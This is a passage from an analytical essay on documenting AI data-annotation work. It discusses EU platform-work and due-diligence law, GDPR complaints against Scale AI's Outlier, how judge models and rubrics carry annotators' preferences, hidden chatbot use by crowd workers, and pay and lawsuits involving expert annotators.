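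Platforms must tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, under what type of contract, and for what average hours and pay. They must also name any intermediaries they use, which could reveal some of the subcontractors that auditors struggle to find. Workers have a right to a written explanation if a platform suspends their account or refuses to pay for their work, and they can ask a person to review the decision. The American whom Outlier suspended for three months for unspecified violations would have had a strong case under these rules if they had worked in Europe.

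Average pay is a weak check because it may leave out unpaid time, as in the earlier pay audit, and can hide how little the lowest-paid workers earn. An inspector would still need individual records.

Employment status may matter more than the averages. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that employers must have a reliable system for measuring their employees' daily working time. An annotator who becomes an employee therefore gains the right to a record of their hours, which a freelancer may not have.

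The directive applies wherever the platform has its headquarters, but only to work done in the EU. A freelancer in Rome who labels images for a Californian platform has these rights, but one in Nairobi or Caracas does not, even if the platform and the client are both in Paris. The same limit excludes the workers in Syria who labelled data for the firm in Sofia. Much of the low-paid annotation that journalists and researchers have documented took place outside the EU, so the directive would not have produced records of it.

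### Checks on suppliers outside Europe

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive covers workers outside the EU through the large companies that buy their services. These companies must look for serious harm to people in their own operations and among their suppliers, and try to prevent or end it. The protected rights include safe working conditions, a living wage for employees and a living income for the self-employed, so a client could not ignore annotators just because their contracts called them freelancers. The directive gives clients some responsibility for their vendors' workers, a responsibility Meta has disputed in the Kenyan lawsuits.

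The EU narrowed the directive in early 2026. It will apply from July 2029, and only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, or to foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Google, Meta and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, but most annotation vendors are not. A large client will scrutinise these vendors only if it considers annotation one of the riskier parts of its supply chain.

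Clients will have to keep evidence of their checks for at least five years and publish an annual statement. They may ask suppliers with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if they cannot reasonably get it another way. This restriction might not do much to limit requests for annotators' pay data, because often only the vendor has the payroll records. However, the law does not require clients to publish the wages they find. The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue companies for damages, so workers' claims will depend on national law.

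### The complaints against Outlier

Workers can also use privacy law to obtain records. On October 27, 2026, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of people who work on Outlier. Each complaint concerns one worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands received one complaint each and the Austrian regulator received two. Scale has no main office in the EU, so the complaints could not go to a single lead regulator.

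The complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and make three allegations:

- Outlier's website contained trackers that sent information about people at work to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- Workers had to go through repeated identity checks that used biometric data, run by a company called Persona.
- Scale did not answer workers' requests for copies of their own data.

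According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers. This figure does not show how many of them experienced the alleged treatment. Scale told The Register that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices to workers and requires their consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

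Whatever regulators decide, Outlier's published policies show how much data the platform can collect. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a privacy policy that covers identity documents, selfies, facial measurements and records of activity. On some projects, a separate tool takes a screenshot of the worker's screen about once a minute, or about 480 in eight hours. An automated system can use the screenshots to flag violations, and Scale may then suspend the worker or withhold pay. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but then they cannot do paid work on those projects.

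Scale told Reuters that workers switch on the screen recording themselves, and that it uses monitoring and identity checks to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. These purposes are reasonable. A client who pays for a doctor's judgment needs to know that a doctor gave it, and accurate time records would also help an auditor. The dispute is partly about whether Scale needs this much data for these purposes.

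Screenshots are poor evidence for workers because Scale normally deletes them after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation. An annotator who notices a missing payment two weeks later may find that the only surviving screenshots are those Scale kept to investigate a suspected violation. Keeping every screenshot for longer would intrude more on workers' privacy. A simple log of start times, finish times and decisions would be more useful in a pay dispute and reveal much less about the worker.

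The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. In a 2017 case about a professional exam, the Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an annotator could probably ask for the labels they gave and the reviewer's comments on them. However, a company can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights.

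Popular AI reports that, according to noyb, four workers asked Scale for their data and received no answer. If so, Scale had detailed information about its workers but left these four without the records they would need to check their pay or challenge a suspension. A ruling in their favour would help them and other workers who made similar requests. Outsiders would still have no right to see the records, but workers could pool their copies, and a union could use these to estimate real hourly pay.

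The right of access covers some people whom the Platform Work Directive leaves out. It applies to companies established in the EU even when the person asking lives elsewhere, so the workers in Syria could probably have asked the Sofia firm for any personal data it held about them. An annotator in Kenya who works for an American platform with no European office generally could not use this right.

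### The missing connection

Neither the AI Act's rules on training data nor AB 2013 requires a company to state what its annotators earned. This omission is understandable, because lawmakers wrote the rules mainly to protect people affected by AI systems and people whose work or personal data went into them. But the rules also leave out facts that would help explain a model, such as how long annotators had for each item.

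The labour rules, by contrast, cover pay and conditions, but neither the Platform Work Directive nor the due diligence directive requires a platform or client to tell workers which model they helped to train. A French inspector might find that annotators on "Pillbox Bratwurst" earned less than the minimum wage but not learn whose chatbot they were rating. An AI regulator could read how a company labelled its data but have no way to find the people who did the work.

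One modest change would be to give each annotation project a number that appears in both the vendor's payroll and the developer's technical documentation. The number need not reveal the client's name or product to the public. But an authority with access to both sets of records could trace a suspicious batch of labels to the conditions in which people produced it, or trace unpaid wages to the company that used the work. In the EU, lawmakers would also have to let AI regulators and labour inspectors share what they find for this to work.

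## Does the case hold when models do the labelling?

An inspector can use a project number to trace a label to a payslip only if a person produced the label. Language models now write, rank and check much of the data that trains other models, so annotation records may matter less over time, especially where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program. For other tasks, developers still pay for human judgment, often from professionals who write the standards that a model then applies. The models that do the labelling also learned from people, whose work may be undocumented.

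### Principles, judges and automatic tests

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early way to replace some annotators. The researchers trained a chatbot to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. First, the model answered provocative requests and used a short list of written principles to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced annotators' choices as preference data. Anyone could read the principles, and the researchers could change them without collecting new labels. They still used annotators' choices to train the model to be helpful.

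A model that compares or scores answers in this way is a judge model. Developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for answers about chest pain, with 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would get:

reward = points earned ÷ points available = (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7

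A doctor who gave 8 points for asking about other symptoms would cut the same answer's reward to 7/15, or about 0.47.

Some tasks can be scored without a human or model judge. If a model writes a program, a computer can run it against a set of tests and give a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two of eight attempts pass, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. Somebody still has to write the tests, and a program that crashes on an empty file will get a reward of 1 if no test includes an empty file. But a copy of the tests would explain that failure much better than any facts about who wrote them.

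Few other kinds of work have such clear tests. Josh Dzieza investigated the consequences in a feature for The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work in fields such as financial analysis. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are now the two main forms of supervision for tasks whose answers a computer cannot check.

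### How much human annotation remains

Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers, years after it showed that a model could do some of this work. In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, which ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic reports that workers on partner platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). It says that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts with them set standards for workers' wellness. It does not disclose those standards in the card.

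The passage names the workers' tasks but does not show how much of the training data they produced. The Claude 4 card's list of data sources, which Stanford CRFM quotes, gives no proportions either.

People even judge code, although computers can test it. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes contractors with software engineering backgrounds who compared code from two models and chose the one they preferred. They followed guidelines from the vendor, Snorkel, and did not know which versions of the models they were comparing. One said the aim was simpler, more maintainable code. Automatic tests measure this poorly, since a badly organised program can pass them all.

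Another set of instructions became public through a leak, which Tom's Guide reported in *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The instructions were in a spreadsheet for Surge AI workers who wrote prompts and answers for Claude. It listed more than 120 websites they could use, including the Mayo Clinic's, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including those of The New York Times and Stanford University. The bans were probably due to licensing or copyright. If a model trained on these answers favoured the Mayo Clinic over Stanford, an investigator without the spreadsheet might wrongly conclude that the annotators distrusted Stanford.

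Demand for annotators appears to be growing. Mercor, a vendor that has supplied OpenAI and Anthropic, told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that "data annotator" ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs. Neither figure measures how much of the labelling people do. Their share may be shrinking even as vendors hire more annotators, because a judge model can label far more data in a day than a person can.

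### What a judge model passes on

A judge built from a chatbot may inherit the preferences of the chatbot's annotators. The project that uses the judge then has no annotators of its own to describe, although the chatbot's annotators influenced its labels. The judge may also add preferences of its own, as the reward models built from Llama and Gemma did in Christian, Thompson and colleagues' experiment. Or it may match one group's views more closely than another's, as the toxicity filter Perspective did in Sap and colleagues' study.

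Recent experiments with rubrics suggest that models still need human judgments to imitate. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested how well different rubrics predicted which of two research reports people preferred. General rubrics written by people did little better than guessing. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question did better, but when the researchers only prompted the model to write them, the preferred and rejected reports received similar scores. Training the model on people's preferences widened the gap markedly. An investigator trying to explain such a rubric would want to know whose preferences the model was trained on.

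*Rubricon* (2026) tested machine-written rubrics in medicine. Its researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,204 prompts from a health dataset and kept another 500 for the test. The model scored higher at every checkpoint when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with those from a rival automatic method. Both sets of rubrics were machine-written, so the result doesn't show that either is as good for training as rubrics written by experts. Experts wrote the rubrics for the final test, so people still decided what counted as success.

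The same judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored the answers in both training and testing. If it scored confident answers too highly, training would have taught the model to sound confident, and the same bias would have raised its test scores. Doctors could check for this by scoring some of the 500 test answers.

A judge can also hide disagreement that it has learned correctly. In the earlier example of a divided panel, 62 percent of annotators' choices favoured answer A, which gave a reward gap of 0.49. Suppose a judge learns exactly that split. Its choices will then depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is:

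P(judge chooses A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.49 ÷ temperature))

| Temperature | Share of the judge's labels for A | Reward gap a new model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 2.45 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Very large |

A developer might set the judge's temperature close to zero so that it gives the same answer every time. Its labels would then agree almost perfectly with one another, and nobody could tell from them that 38 percent of the original choices had favoured B.

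### Documenting a machine label

Machine labelling is easier to document than human work in several ways. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, how the model received the text, the sampling settings (such as temperature), and how the researchers checked the results. Such details matter in their own audit of research papers, for example, because Gemini did most of the coding.

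| What to record | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Gemini-3.1-Pro matched the settled human answers 79.9% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 72.4% |
| Decision rules | The researchers told the model to split doubtful cases into separate tasks, which may have raised the total number of tasks |
| Text supplied | Gemini read whole papers; three models with downloadable weights read only selected or shortened text, which may partly explain their lower scores |
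| Checks | Twelve people hand-coded the papers used to test the models |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues published their whole prompt and told the model to quote the words that supported each number it extracted. Few human annotators leave such a record. *RubricOpt* (2026) similarly keeps the evidence for every change to a rubric that its software accepts. Such records also pose no risk to a worker's privacy.

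Gemini was also much cheaper than the human coders. Its coding of 2,667 tasks cost €8,300, or about €3 each. The human coding cost an estimated €6,300 for 72 tasks, or about €88 each, although that price included a second opinion and time to settle disagreements. But without those 72 tasks, the researchers could not have known how far to trust Gemini's coding, so they documented the human coders too, including their academic positions, genders and countries of origin.

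A reader who knows a judge model's version, prompt and temperature can repeat the labelling while the model remains available, but won't know whose preferences it learned, which leaves part of its behaviour unexplained. A fuller record would link to the record of the annotation used to train the judge, if its developer has published one.

### Chatbot answers in human data

A dataset can also contain machine labels without its creators knowing. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a classifier that recognises machine-written text. Workers had a good reason to use one because they could earn more by finishing faster.

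The researchers warn that the figure may not apply to tasks that suit chatbots less well. Someone who only has to click "None" saves little time by asking a chatbot. The estimate is also more than three years old. Chatbots have since become far more capable and popular, while some platforms have begun to monitor workers closely. The estimate is so a poor guide to the current rate, but it shows that hiring people doesn't guarantee human answers.

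Suppose 40 percent of annotators use a chatbot and three people label each item. The chance that at least one of the three answers came from a chatbot is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Chatbot answers would be in the majority for about 35 percent of items. A record that accurately described the annotators' countries, ages and beliefs could still mislead readers about whose judgments the labels contain.

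Agreement scores would make the problem harder to notice. Suppose two people working alone agree on 60 percent of items, and a chatbot agrees with a person equally often. If both workers use the chatbot in 16 percent of pairs, and it gives them the same answers, average agreement rises to about 66 percent (0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × 60). The client would probably take the increase as a sign of better work.

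Hidden chatbot use can also distort pay. If a task takes six minutes by hand and three with a chatbot, and 40% of the tasks are done with a chatbot, the average time is 4.8 minutes. A platform that wants to pay $3 an hour would then set the price at $0.24 per task, and someone working by hand would earn only $2.40 an hour.

Clients could reduce the problem by asking annotators what tools they used and promising not to penalise honest answers. They could also allow chatbots for some tasks and record which answers involved one. Checking up on workers is more intrusive. Veselovsky and colleagues' method relied on recording keystrokes, a practice at issue in the privacy complaints against Scale AI. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters report that, according to the complaints, up to 19 trackers followed Outlier's workers and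 some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale rejects the allegations. Proving that a person did the work may therefore require surveillance that a labour auditor would object to.

### Lawyers, physicists and screenwriters

As models take over simpler labelling, vendors are recruiting more specialists. Experts now make up 30 percent of the participants on Prolific, and published language research has also moved from crowd workers towards students and hired experts. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. These advertised rates don't show what most experts earn or how many hours they get.

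Katya, a worker in Dzieza's feature, had lost content marketing work to AI. After an interview with an AI system, she accepted a job from Mercor that required her to install monitoring software. She joined hundreds of people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well, but nobody told her who the client was. The project stopped after two days and never resumed.

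Another worker, a screenwriter, describes similar interruptions in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026). The screenwriter was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and would lose access to chat channels and documents without warning. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and then restarted the work at much lower rates.

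Several disputes have reached the courts:

- In May 2025, a proposed class action accused Surge AI of wrongly treating annotators as independent contractors and denying them protections such as the minimum wage and overtime, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).
- A similar lawsuit against Mercor followed in May 2026. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that it concerns more than 30,000 people.
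- In April 2026, Mercor contractors filed at least four class actions over an alleged data breach the month before, according to HR Dive. The Jerusalem Post later counted at least seven lawsuits over the company's handling of data. One alleges that Mercor exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor denies wrongdoing.

### What changes when annotators are specialists

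When work pays $400 an hour, the minimum wage is no longer a useful test of fair treatment. An auditor should look at how much work people received, how much notice they had before it ended, and whether they were paid for interviews and training. Suppose a copywriter earns $45 an hour for two eight-hour days and then has no work for the rest of a fortnight. Her hourly rate looks good, but her income for those two weeks is $720. She may be free to work elsewhere, but she can't easily plan around a project that could resume at any time. A record of hourly pay alone would not show how little she earned over the fortnight or how unpredictable the work was.

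Professional qualifications make annotators easier to identify, since there are far fewer condensed matter physicists than crowd workers. They also give vendors a reason to collect identity documents and recorded interviews. The lawsuits against Mercor are a warning against storing so much of this information in one place. An auditor could check a licence and record that it was valid without keeping a copy.

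Rubrics make some parts of a model's behaviour easier to explain. If a medical chatbot constantly recommends emergency care, a reader of the chest pain rubric can see that the recommendation earned half the points, without knowing the doctor's age or politics. But one rubric can influence many more scores than one preference label. If a developer trains on the same prompt ten times, with eight answers each time, a single doctor's criteria determine 80 rewards. So it matters more why the doctor chose those points, whether other doctors agreed, and whether a reviewer changed the criteria. Finding out should also take less work, because fewer people wrote the criteria.

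The word "expert" can be misleading in a record. Mercor's next job for Katya was to judge whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. Her marketing experience did not make her an expert on what English learners in those countries need. A useful record would state each annotator's experience relevant to the task, even when the vendor advertises all its workers as experts.
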